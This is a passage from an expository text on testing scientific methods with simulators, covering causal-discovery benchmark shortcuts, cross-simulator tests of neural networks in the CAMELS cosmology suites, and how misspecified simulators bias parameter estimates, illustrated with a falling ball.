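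The original shortcut is still turning up in new benchmarks. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, built a generator for time series and, prompted by reviewers' questions, measured its varsortability, which was 0.93. They scored algorithms by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph:

| Method | Raw data | Rescaled data |
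|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

DYNOTEARS led the best competing algorithm by 0.23 on raw data but by only 0.05 after rescaling. A random order still does well because many arrows run from an earlier moment to a later one, which fixes their direction. The shortcut could apply to only one to three arrows in each graph. Ferdous and Gani now include rescaled data and both simple baselines in the toolkit, so users can see how much of an algorithm's score could be achieved without causal reasoning.

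### The debate over synthetic benchmarks

Findings like these strengthened a broader complaint that researchers test causal methods almost entirely on invented data. A simulator can contain only what its designer knows how to model, and designers may favour their own methods, as Siepe and colleagues warned. In *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) accept both criticisms but blame the way researchers design the tests, and argue that synthetic tests are indispensable. To know what a vaccine did for one person, a researcher would have to see that person both with and without it. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect, but only a simulator supplies both outcomes for one individual.

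Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, a popular method for making half-real data. It trains a generative model on a real data set and produces new data with an average treatment effect that the tester chooses. They first reproduced its published error of 0.17, for a true effect of 4.02. With 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the worst was 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the data set, the average was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45. The ranking of the causal methods under test also changed from one seed or version to another. They conclude that researchers should first test such generators on fully synthetic data, where the true effect is known exactly.

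Poinsot and colleagues ask testers to state five things: the causal models covered, the questions asked, the training data, the algorithm that generates the test problems, and how often it produces each kind of problem. Testers often omit the last, though it can determine which method has the best average. They also recommend starting with a simple test, adding one complication at a time, and testing the method outside the conditions under which it should work. They did this with CausalNF, a neural network that predicts what would have happened under a different action. Breaking one of its mathematical assumptions did almost no harm in one simulation. In another, two different mechanisms produced identical observations, and CausalNF consistently learned the same one, so its predictions were badly wrong whenever the other was true.

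*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) is software that implements these recommendations. The tester describes a whole class of test problems, called a Space of Interest, by features such as the number of variables, the density of arrows, the type of mechanism, the question and the sample size. The program draws causal models at random from the class, generates data from each, and computes the true answers by intervening in the simulated model.

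In one experiment, Panayiotou and colleagues had four neural methods estimate average treatment effects on 500 random models from each class. On linear models, a method called DCM had the lowest mean squared error, 0.15, against 0.42 to 0.46 for the others. On models made of small neural networks, it had the highest, 0.028, against 0.009 to 0.016. A benchmark with only one of these classes would have ranked DCM either first or last. On linear models, DCM's error was occasionally as large as 34 despite its low average, and another method, VACA, failed on 53% of the problems, so its average can cover only the ones it finished.

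The software is mathematically guaranteed to give every problem in the stated class some chance of coming up, provided the variables have a limited number of possible values and the mechanisms are sufficiently detailed. The chances aren't necessarily equal. Linear models, for instance, are unlikely to appear unless the tester asks for them, so a method that fails on linear data could still do well on average over a broad class.

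Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, doubt that any class can be neutral. They compared FLOP, which isn't designed to choose between graphs that fit the correlations equally well, with DirectLiNGAM, which uses the shape of the noise to determine the direction of every arrow. FLOP did better on random graphs of 50 variables, even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, because the correlations alone determine most arrows in such graphs. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables. FLOP found the links, but 50 different sets of arrows fitted the correlations equally well, so it had to choose at random.

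Kugler and colleagues argue that removing one clue from a benchmark introduces another bias. For example, one redesigned generator evens out the variances but also restricts the strengths of the arrows, which brings the data closer to cases where a real cause leaves almost no correlation. They also question whether testers should always remove the variance clue, since there is evidence that some real data have it. An algorithm that uses the clue may be reasonable when the variables share a meaningful scale. They want researchers to present each benchmark as a set of assumptions that a practitioner can accept or reject for a particular application.

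A practitioner then has to decide which class resembles the application. Panayiotou and colleagues hope to automate this choice by matching real data to classes of models, but they warn that the same observations can fit many classes. For now the choice depends on knowledge of the field, which researchers can supplement with tests on physical devices whose causes they know.

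## Testing on a simulator the model has not seen

A tester who can't tell which assumptions a simulator and a candidate share can use a second simulator, preferably one that other people wrote. In a *frozen-model test*, the tester trains the candidate on the first simulator, stops changing it, and scores it on data from the second, which represents the same process with different physics or different code. For the falling ball, a second simulator that includes air would expose the fault in a program trained on data without it, even without measurements of a real ball.

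The candidate has to stay frozen because any retraining on the second simulator would let it adapt to that simulator's peculiarities, making the test another matched one. Neither simulator has to be right for the test to be useful. If a candidate works on one plausible simulator and fails on another, its user has no good reason to expect it to work on real data.

### CAMELS

Cosmologists have built a large collection of simulations for this purpose. The equations for gravity are well known, but gas, stars and black holes are harder to simulate because much of what they do happens on very small scales. In a typical run, the smallest unit of gas is about 19 million times as heavy as the Sun, so the program can't follow individual exploding stars. Instead it uses a *subgrid model*, a recipe for their average effect. These recipes differ most in how they treat *feedback*, the energy that exploding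 stars and growing black holes put back into the gas. Feedback can drive gas out of a galaxy and slow star formation.

The CAMELS project (Cosmology and Astrophysics with Machine Learning Simulations) runs many small simulations with several such programs. A *suite* is the set of runs made with one program and its subgrid model. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) counts more than 15,000 simulations in the project, 8,925 of them with gas. *FastPM* (2026) counts nine suites with gas and reports that one run in the IllustrisTNG suite takes about 3,000 processor hours.

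*The CAMELS project* (Ni, Genel and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of the early suites. Each run covers a cube about 120 million light years wide. In 1,000 runs per suite, the matter density Ωm varies from 0.1 to 0.5, the clumpiness σ8 varies from 0.6 to 1.0, and four other settings change the strength of the feedback. Another 27 runs keep every setting at its standard value and differ only in their random starting conditions. A tester can therefore check whether a network trained on one suite still works when the feedback recipe changes.

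### The first cross-tests

Early results were discouraging. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate Ωm from the properties of a single galaxy, such as its mass in stars and how fast matter orbits inside it. When they trained on the IllustrisTNG suite and tested on new runs from the same suite, the typical error was about 0.034. The networks mostly failed when trained on IllustrisTNG and tested on another suite, SIMBA, or the other way round. For the same Ωm, the two simulation programs make galaxies with different combinations of properties, so many galaxies in the test suite were unlike any in the training data.

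de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies*, had more success with whole groups of about 1,000 galaxies. They used a *graph neural network*, which treats each galaxy as a point and passes information between neighbours. Its inputs were the galaxies' positions and their velocities along the line of sight. They trained separate networks on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and a third suite, ASTRID, and tested them on five different programs. Only the ASTRID network worked across the board. They suggest that this is because the number of galaxies varies much more in ASTRID, from about 30 to 5,000 per run, so the other suites held few surprises.

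They then added each galaxy's stellar mass to the inputs. The ASTRID network became more accurate on ASTRID and less accurate on most of the other suites:

| Inputs | Error in Ωm on ASTRID | Error in Ωm on the other suites |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | 0.043 | 0.015 to 0.047 |
| Positions, velocities and stellar mass | 0.039 | 0.032 to 0.077 |

Magneticum was an exception among the other suites, as some scores there improved. If it had been the only other suite available, the researchers would have concluded that stellar mass made the network better in every way. The scores without stellar mass are slightly better than they should be, because they leave out one very bad prediction on ASTRID and four on Magneticum.

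Networks trained on ASTRID don't always work on other simulators. *An Observationally Driven Multifield Approach for Probing the Circum-Galactic Medium* (2023) trained neural networks to estimate the mass of a galaxy's halo from X-ray maps. The networks trained on ASTRID made errors far larger than their stated uncertainties on both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA.

### The CAMELS-CROCODILE test

In September 2026, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues repeated the test with larger volumes and a new simulator, GADGET4-Osaka (*The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*). In IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID, the strength of the winds that supernovae drive depends on properties of the whole galaxy or its halo. In GADGET4-Osaka, it depends on the density and temperature of the nearby gas, with values taken from detailed simulations of the bubbles that supernovae blow. At standard settings, feedback weakens the clustering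 of matter by up to 27% in IllustrisTNG but by only a few per cent in the CROCODILE simulations.

The model tested was a graph neural network from *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026), trained on data from a set of 1,024 IllustrisTNG runs that vary 35 settings. It estimates Ωm and σ8, with an error bar for each, from the positions and line-of-sight velocities of the galaxies in a cube about 240 million light years wide. Nagamine and colleagues applied it without retraining to 201 CROCODILE runs, which vary 26 settings.

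They first had to give the network the same kind of galaxies as in training. The original rule kept galaxies with at least 20 star particles, but the mass of a star particle differs by up to a factor of four between CROCODILE runs, so that rule would have selected different galaxies in different runs. They set an equivalent minimum mass instead. When they tried a looser minimum on the first 128 runs, the typical error changed by at most 5%.

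The table gives the root mean squared errors. The last row is a baseline, calculated for true values spread evenly over the simulated ranges.

| Test | Error in Ωm | Error in σ8 |
|---|---|---|
| New IllustrisTNG runs | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| All 201 CROCODILE runs | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| 155 CROCODILE runs within the training range of galaxy numbers | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Always answering 0.30 for Ωm and 0.80 for σ8 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

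On CROCODILE, the network did worse than a constant guess for both numbers. Its estimates were usually too close to the middle of the range, but a few were much further off. For several runs with a true Ωm between about 0.35 and 0.5, it estimated values between 0.07 and 0.12, and for one it estimated a negative matter density, which is impossible.

The error bars were also much too small. For each run, the researchers divided the squared error by the square of the stated error bar. This ratio should average about 1, but it averaged 30 for Ωm and 25 for σ8, so a typical error was five or more times the stated error bar. These averages leave out the three worst runs for each parameter, and including them raises the averages to 56 and 265. Nagamine and colleagues consider the misleading error bars the more dangerous fault, because they were narrow and nothing in the network's output showed that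 they were wrong. With real data, nobody would have the true values to check the results against.

### Too many galaxies

The researchers then looked for what the failures had in common. The 1,024 IllustrisTNG runs had at most 24,396 galaxies each, and 46 of the CROCODILE runs had more. Without those 46, the error in Ωm fell from 0.132 to 0.053, about 1.5 times the error on IllustrisTNG. The 46 runs make up 23% of the test but account for nearly nine-tenths of the total squared error. Their root mean squared error is about 0.26, more than twice that of a constant guess.

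These runs combined weak supernova feedback with high Ωm and σ8, all of which tend to produce more galaxies. Among runs with similar numbers of galaxies, the strength of the feedback had no clear relation to the error in Ωm. The other settings did not help predict the size of that error either, once the researchers had accounted for the number of galaxies. The network's errors in Ωm therefore came mostly from *extrapolation*, or use outside the range of its training data, which the Beyond-2pt organisers had designed their challenge to avoid.

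The network underestimated Ωm in runs with many galaxies, even though more matter generally means more galaxies. A controlled experiment helps to explain why. One CROCODILE setting fixes how many star particles each unit of gas can form. Raising it from 1 to 4, with everything else unchanged, increased the number of galaxies from 5,100 to 9,200, possibly because the supernova energy then arrives in smaller packets that do less to stop stars forming. The true values stayed at 0.30 for Ωm and 0.80 for σ8, but the network's estimate of Ωm fell from 0.34 to 0.31 and its estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89. It had evidently learned from IllustrisTNG to associate extra galaxies with clumpier matter, which means a higher σ8.

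The most crowded CROCODILE run had about 80,000 galaxies. If the estimate of Ωm kept falling at the rate seen in the experiment, it would drop by only about 0.1 between 9,200 and 80,000 galaxies, so it must fall much more steeply outside the training range. The IllustrisTNG network that de Santi and colleagues tested on Magneticum, which also has unusually many galaxies, had failed in the same way, returning values between 0.1 and 0.15 even when the true Ωm was 0.5.

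Anyone using the network on a real survey could count the galaxies first and reject any region with more than 24,396. That would prevent the worst errors in Ωm, but the remaining error bars would still be too small. For the 155 runs inside the range, the average squared error in units of the stated uncertainty was 4.6 for Ωm and 22 for σ8. Extrapolation therefore isn't the main problem with σ8. Nagamine and colleagues think the network's sensitivity to extra galaxies may be responsible, since feedback in CROCODILE can greatly change the number of galaxies while σ8 stays the same.

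### A narrower test would have passed the network

The same network did well on the 27 CROCODILE runs at standard settings. Its estimates were too high by only 0.013 for Ωm and 0.028 for σ8 on average, and the average squared error in units of the stated uncertainty was 1.1 and 1.4, close to the ideal value of 1. When the researchers changed Ωm alone, the estimates followed it, with some shrinkage:

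| True Ωm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The runs at standard settings had about 6,000 galaxies each, well inside the training range. Someone who had tested the network only on these runs would have reported that it works on a simulator with unfamiliar physics and states its uncertainty correctly. A frozen-model test therefore has to vary the second simulator's settings as widely as it varies the values the network has to predict.

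The experiment with star particles moved the estimate of σ8 by about 2.5 of the network's own error bars, even though it stayed at the standard cosmology. Nobody knows which feedback setting matches the real Universe, so the error bar should allow for the difference between settings. The network's failure on unusual simulated universes with 80,000 galaxies may matter less, because other observations already constrain the main cosmological numbers to within a few per cent.

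Some networks do transfer well. Thakkar and Shah (2026), in *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*, trained networks to label each galaxy's surroundings as a void, sheet, filament or dense knot. They tried every pairing of IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID, with 100 new runs per suite. On runs from the training suite, their best network had an average F1 score between 0.65 and 0.68. Training on a different suite lowered the score by 0.025 at most, and on IllustrisTNG runs the network trained on SIMBA did slightly better than the one trained on IllustrisTNG. The number of galaxies mattered more, and scores fell as low as 0.2 in some runs with fewer than about 100 galaxies. The F1 score counts correct labels, so it doesn't measure the kind of overconfidence found in CROCODILE.

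### Training on several simulators

One remedy is to train on more than one simulator, so that the network can't rely on features peculiar to any one of them. *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) did this for the absorption pattern that hydrogen gas leaves in the light of distant quasars. Training on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA together gave unbiased results on both. Since both suites had supplied training data, the result doesn't show how the network would do on a third. A follow-up to the single-galaxy study, also called *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2023), tested a network trained on two suites on a third, and the network still failed.

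A network trained on data from several simulators can learn to identify which one produced the data and apply a rule specific to it, which doesn't help with a new simulator. Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE*. Their network compresses a map of hydrogen gas into a list of numbers and estimates Ωm and σ8 from them. During training, a second network predicts from the same numbers which simulator made the map, and the first network is penalized when those predictions are accurate.

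For a network trained on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, the penalty reduced the guesser's score from 0.97 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On simulators left out of training, Jo and colleagues report an average improvement over an ordinary network of about 17% for Ωm and 38% for σ8. The penalty seems to have a drawback, because the compressed numbers also became less closely related to Ωm and σ8. Some clues that identify the simulator are probably useful for the estimate too.

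Other researchers also train the network on unlabelled data from the test simulator, a technique called *domain adaptation*. *HaloFlow II* (2026) uses it to estimate the masses of halos from images of their galaxies. The network learns a common representation of images from both simulators, without receiving the true masses for the test simulator. Jo and colleagues don't count this as generalisation, because the network has learned about the test data indirectly. An analyst can still use the technique on a real survey, which provides only unlabelled images. But a good score after adapting to one simulator doesn't show that the network would work on another without adapting again.

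The results so far suggest that the breadth of the training data matters more than the number of simulators. A network trained on ASTRID alone transferred to four other programs because the runs in ASTRID differ widely from one another. Training on two narrower suites together wasn't enough for the single-galaxy network. Nagamine and colleagues plan to train on CROCODILE and IllustrisTNG together, which will test this more directly.

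### How independent the simulators are

A cross-test can only reveal errors that the simulators don't share. The programs behind SIMBA, ASTRID and Magneticum all derive from one called GADGET-3, and CROCODILE's builds on its successor, GADGET-4. IllustrisTNG's program, AREPO, treats gas differently, but Volker Springel created both AREPO and GADGET. Nagamine and colleagues also note that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID have similarly structured feedback, and that their developers tuned them to similar observations of the nearby Universe. EAGLE's developers, for example, tuned their model to the number of galaxies of each mass, galaxy sizes and black hole masses.

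Suppose that every simulator's error in some quantity is the sum of a shared part, typically 3 units in size, and a separate part, typically 1 unit. Nine such simulators differ from one another by only about 1, so an analyst who treats them as independent would expect their average to be accurate to about 1/√9, or 0.33. The typical error of the average is actually

√(3² + 0.33²) ≈ 3.02

which is hardly better than the 3.16 of a single simulator. Adding more simulators from the same family reduces only the 0.33.

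A network can also rely on an error that several simulators share, and testing it on those simulators won't reveal the problem. Ni and colleagues found that a network that worked on both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA gave biased values of σ8 on ASTRID and Magneticum. It may have relied on something that the first two suites had in common by chance.

Agreement between simulators is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. If developers tuned two programs to the same count of galaxies, matching counts are no evidence that either program is right about anything else. Jo and colleagues note that simulators differ most on quantities they were not tuned to match. CROCODILE and IllustrisTNG agree to within 10% on how many stars typically form in small and medium-sized halos. This agreement is more impressive because CROCODILE's supernova recipe comes from simulated bubbles, not from the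 properties of galaxies. But the two differ by up to a factor of 2.5 in the heaviest halos, where black holes matter more.

Two simulators can produce similar totals by accident, so a tester who compares only totals may wrongly conclude that their populations are nearly identical. With one star particle per unit of gas, CROCODILE has a total number of galaxies within 2% of IllustrisTNG's. But it has more of the smallest galaxies and 15% to 60% fewer of the larger ones, and the two differences happen to cancel.

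A failed cross-test is stronger evidence than a pass because it holds even if the simulators aren't independent. If a network is right on one simulator and wrong on another, its answers depend on physics that cosmologists haven't settled, and that is enough reason to distrust its error bars. A pass shows only that the differences between those particular simulators did no harm. Jo and colleagues are not sure that even the full range of CAMELS suites includes the real Universe. If it doesn't, a network trained on all of them would still be extrapolating on real data, as the IllustrisTNG network was on the most crowded CROCODILE runs.

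## When the simulator differs from nature

Comparing simulators with one another can't expose an error they all share. Data from nature can, but only if the researcher collects data that the faulty simulators can't reproduce.

### A real ball in air

Suppose a tester drops a real ball, which the air slows down, while the simulator and the formula g = 2h/t² both still leave out the air. The *terminal speed* is the speed at which drag balances the ball's weight, so that it stops accelerating. If the terminal speed v is 30 m/s and drag grows with the square of the speed, the time to fall a height h is

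t = (v/g) × arccosh(e^(gh/v²))

where arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine, a standard calculator function. For 10 m the time is 1.454 seconds instead of 1.428, and the formula converts it to 9.46 for g.

Every simulated test still passes. But after 100 real drops the standard error is 0.026, so the estimate of 9.46 is about 13 standard errors below the true value of 9.81. The 95% interval runs from 9.41 to 9.51, and more drops would only narrow it around the wrong value.

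Nor would further drops from 10 m reveal the fault. The real readings form a bell curve centred on 1.454 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.02. The simulator produces exactly the same curve when g is 9.46, so there is no difference to find. Changing the height does reveal it. In this table, the tester averages 100 readings at each height before calculating g:

| Height | Delay caused by air | Estimate of g | Standard error | Estimate if the cause were a slow stopwatch |
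|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.001 s | 9.77 | 0.09 | 8.77 |
| 10 m | 0.026 s | 9.46 | 0.03 | 9.46 |
| 20 m | 0.074 s | 9.13 | 0.02 | 9.56 |

The estimates from 10 m and 20 m differ by about 11 times the standard error of the difference. Gravity is nearly the same at both heights, so the model must have left something out. The last column shows what the estimates would be if there were no air but the stopwatch always ran 0.026 seconds too long. That error would shrink with height, because a fixed delay is a smaller fraction of a longer fall. At 10 m, ignoring air resistance and using the faulty stopwatch give the same estimate, so a tester needs another height to tell them apart.

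### What misspecification means

Statisticians call a simulator *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the real data. Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, write this as

P_θ ≠ G for every θ

where P_θ is the distribution of data that the simulator produces with parameters θ, and G is the distribution of the real data. They add that, taken strictly, this is true of every realistic simulator to some degree.

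By this definition, the simulator without air is misspecified for drops from three heights but not for drops from 10 m alone, because g = 9.46 reproduces those perfectly. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard definition is too weak for scientists whose parameters have a physical meaning, because a simulator can reproduce the distribution of the data exactly with the wrong parameter. In their example, real measurements scatter around a true value, but the simulator adds a fixed offset to every measurement. If a room's true temperature is 20 degrees and the simulated thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the simulator matches the real readings with a temperature of 18, and the estimate settles on 18 as readings accumulate.

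When no setting fits exactly, the estimate settles on the value that brings the simulator closest to the data, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value. This value depends on which data the researcher collects. For example, fitting one value of g to equal numbers of drops from 1, 10 and 20 m gives about 9.25, while fitting each height separately gives values that average 9.45, because the longer falls have more weight in the combined fit.

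Ruhlmann and colleagues therefore use the word more broadly, for any unacceptably large mismatch between the assumed model and the real process, whether in the simulator, the noise or the prior.

### Checking whether the simulator could have produced the data

A researcher can look for misspecification before estimating anything by running a *prior predictive check*. This means drawing parameter values from the prior, simulating data with each, and seeing whether the real data would be unusual among the results. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, measure misspecification as the distance between the distribution of these simulated data and that of the real observations.

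The result of the check depends on the prior. If the tester allows any g between 9 and 10.5 m/s², simulated falls from 10 m take between 1.38 and 1.49 seconds. The real average of 1.454 seconds lies within that range, so the check misses the simulator's fault. If the tester allows only the values found on the Earth's surface, 9.78 to 9.83 m/s², the simulated times lie between 1.426 and 1.430 seconds. The real average is then 12 standard errors outside that range, and the check detects the fault.

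Whether the check detects the difference also depends on what the researcher compares. With the wide prior, the real times from 1, 10 and 20 m each look ordinary when checked separately. But without air resistance, a fall from 20 m always takes √2 (1.414) times as long as a fall from 10 m, whatever the value of g. The real ratio is 1.440, about ten standard errors higher. Pierre and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which an observation is within the simulated range on each axis, but the simulator never produces that combination.

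Cosmologists have a harder version of this problem because they can observe only one universe. They can't compare a distribution of observations with a distribution of simulations, so they can conclude that the simulator is wrong only when the single observation lies outside everything it produces. Extracting more detail from the observation makes them more likely to notice a mismatch, but it also makes the analysis rely on more features that the simulator may have got wrong.

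### Two diagnostics from galaxy clustering

Pierre and colleagues studied an analysis from the SimBIG project that had shown signs of this trouble. It used the same BOSS survey that Beutler and colleagues had tested with simulated catalogues. The project had simulated 20,000 galaxy catalogues, each with more than 100,000 galaxies, and used a wavelet scattering transform to reduce each one to 3,677 numbers. These numbers measure how strongly galaxies cluster at each scale and how clustering at one scale relates to clustering at another. Neural networks trained on them estimated posteriors for the matter density Ωm, the clumpiness σ8 and three other cosmological parameters.

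One of the researchers' two diagnostics is to change the simulator, much like the cross-tests in CAMELS. They apply the trained networks to three sets of test catalogues with known parameters. The first set has 500 catalogues from the training simulator. The second has 500 that use a different program to identify dark matter halos and a simpler rule for placing galaxies. The third has 1,000 that use different simulations of gravity and another halo program. For each catalogue, the researchers divide the error of the estimate by its stated standard deviation. If the networks are robust, these scores have the same distribution in all three sets. In the original analysis, the estimates of σ8 shifted when the simulator changed.

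A network can pass that test and still fail on the real survey, which may differ from all three simulators. The other diagnostic therefore uses the real observation, even though nobody knows its true parameters. The researchers train several networks that score almost equally well on simulated data, then give each one the real observation. Because the networks have learned the same task, they should agree on data like their training data, but they may disagree on data unlike it. The score is the average difference between every pair of posteriors, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Three such networks gave clearly different posteriors for BOSS, which suggested that the real data lay outside the training range.

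A plot supported this conclusion. In the three combinations of the 3,677 numbers that vary least across the simulations, the real survey lay well outside the cloud of simulated points. The ratio of fall times can reveal a mismatch in the same way, because it is fixed in the simulator but not in nature.

Neither diagnostic would detect the error for the ball dropped from 10 m. Its fall time is well within the training range, so networks trained on simulations without air resistance would all give 9.46. A second simulator would help only if it included air resistance.

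Pierre and colleagues then repaired the analysis. They compared the average of each of the 3,677 numbers in the original test set with its average in the set that used the different halo program, which has the same true cosmology. They dropped every number whose average differed by more than one standard deviation, which was just under half of them. Most of the dropped numbers described small scales, and some had differed by 12 standard deviations.

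After this step the estimates were much more robust to a change of simulator, but the networks' estimates for the real survey still disagreed. The researchers therefore retrained the networks with an extra layer that transforms the remaining numbers, and added a penalty for leaving the real observation far from the simulated ones. Too small a penalty has no effect, while too large a penalty makes the layer turn every catalogue into nearly the same numbers, so that the networks return the prior. The researchers chose the smallest penalty at which the disagreement between networks dropped sharply.

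The repaired analysis gave 0.32 for Ωm and 0.80 for σ8, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. These estimates are 1.4 and 3.1 times as precise, respectively, as those from the standard power spectrum analysis. The networks had less information after the repair, but the posterior was slightly narrower because the final answer combines ten networks, which now agreed with each other.

That agreement is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the researchers chose the penalty by that score, and networks that had all collapsed to the prior would agree perfectly. They checked for a collapse by retraining with a narrower prior on Ωm, and the estimate didn't move towards the new prior's centre. The better evidence comes from the set of 1,000 catalogues that they hadn't used for training or for choosing which numbers to drop. The σ8 estimates from these catalogues now matched those from the other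 two sets. All three sets still start from simulated dark matter and its halos, so the test can't reveal an error in that shared approach.

The repair also has a drawback for anyone who wants to improve the simulator. The transformation mixes the numbers freely, so nobody can tell which features of the galaxy distribution now determine the result. Pierre and colleagues write that their method shouldn't replace work on the simulator itself.

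### Adding a discrepancy term

An older repair leaves the simulator unchanged and adds the discrepancy term δ to its output. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) gives δ a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves, so that the discrepancy can vary with the experimental conditions. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* recommends adding the term when the errors left after fitting show a pattern across those conditions.

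The ball shows such a pattern. With g at the fitted value of 9.25, the model's fall time is 0.013 seconds too long from 1 m, 0.016 too long from 10 m and 0.014 too short from 20 m. Each averaged time has a standard error of only 0.002 seconds. *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) introduces the subject with a similar example, in which an unknown g is estimated from the recorded positions of a ball fired vertically.

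Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested the discrepancy term on an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The simulator says that work equals β times effort. In reality the machine loses some work to friction:

work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

For very small efforts the losses vanish, so the true value of β is 0.65. At an effort of 4, the machine does 17% less work than the simulator predicts. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, lists the estimates of β from a fit that ignores the discrepancy, with the posterior standard deviation in brackets:

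| Range of effort | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

As with the ball, the estimate depends on where the researcher measures, and more data narrow the uncertainty around a wrong value. In the highest range, the estimate is 5 standard deviations from the true value with 11 observations and 17 standard deviations from it with 91. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* reports the same combination of bias and overconfidence for two physical parameters in a model of blood flow.

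Adding a discrepancy term with a generic prior made the posterior for β much wider, and more data no longer narrowed it. The posterior still missed 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more data, but predictions beyond that range were unreliable.

O'Hagan explains that the data can't determine the parameter's value because, for any value, adding some discrepancy to the simulator's output makes it match reality perfectly. For the fall time at 10 m, that discrepancy is +0.026 seconds if g is 9.81 and −0.037 seconds if g is 9. Unlimited drops from every height would determine only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy, and the split between gravity and the discrepancy would depend on the prior.

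The researcher therefore has to know something about the error. Air can delay a falling ball but can't speed it up, so the discrepancy can't be negative. This rules out g = 9 and all other values below 9.77, the estimate from 1 m, give or take its standard error. Physics also implies that the effect of air on the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the height. Extending a straight line through the estimates from 10 m and 20 m to a height of zero gives 9.79, with a standard error of 0.05, which agrees with the true value.

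Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan likewise used prior knowledge in the machine example. They required the loss to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to be increasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. They recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors like these. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reworks the example and also finds that the discrepancy model does well with this kind of prior, but notes that such specific conditions are hard to obtain. In a new field, a researcher who knew that much about the simulator's error could often correct the simulator instead.

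### Learning the error from unlabelled observations

O'Callaghan and colleagues try to learn the simulator's error from many real observations whose true parameters are unknown. They first use simulated data to train one network to imitate the simulator and another to return posteriors. Then they add an error model between the simulator's output and the observation, using a bell curve centred on the simulated value with a width that is either constant or varies with the parameters. They adjust the error model and the posterior network together to make the real observations as probable as possible. Finally, they hold the error model fixed and continue training the posterior network on simulations with the learned error added. On several test problems with faulty simulators, this method produced better calibrated posteriors than earlier methods did.

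An error model of this form can widen a posterior, but it has no term for a constant shift. Suppose someone times a ball once at each of many places on Earth, with a prior that keeps g between 9.78 and 9.83. The error model can explain a delay of 0.026 seconds only as extra scatter, so it would raise the stated noise from 0.02 seconds to √(0.02² + 0.026²), or about 0.033. The error bars become more realistic, but the delay remains. With a wide prior on g, the method might find nothing to correct.

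O'Callaghan and colleagues assume that the parameters keep their physical meaning in the real process and that the chosen family of error models can describe the corruption. They prove that their method finds the best fit within that family, but point out that this doesn't guarantee correct coverage.

Zaballa and Hui (2026), in *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification*, adjust a trained network to real data from many experimental conditions and measure how much it changes in each. A large change that also improves the predictions suggests where the simulator is wrong. They tested this on a cell signalling model, using 940 measurements from four cell lines. The true parameters were unknown, so they fixed the parameters at the values that best fitted the data while adjusting the network. The adjusted network predicted the measurements better, and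 its posteriors generally moved towards those values. Zaballa and Hui don't treat the values as the truth, which is a necessary caution. For the ball, the best-fitting g over three heights is 9.25, so moving towards it would make the estimate worse.

### Correcting from real cases with known answers

The most direct evidence of the simulator's error comes from real cases where someone has measured the parameter another way. If the tester drops the ball where g is known to be 9.81 and gets 9.46, later estimates need multiplying by 1.037. (Roboticists correct simulated success rates in a similar way, using paired trials in the simulator and the real world.) The correction works elsewhere on Earth if the height, the ball and the air stay the same. For drops from 20 m, however, the corrected estimate is 9.46 instead of 9.81. On the Moon, which has no air to correct for, the correction would turn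 an accurate 1.62 into 1.68.

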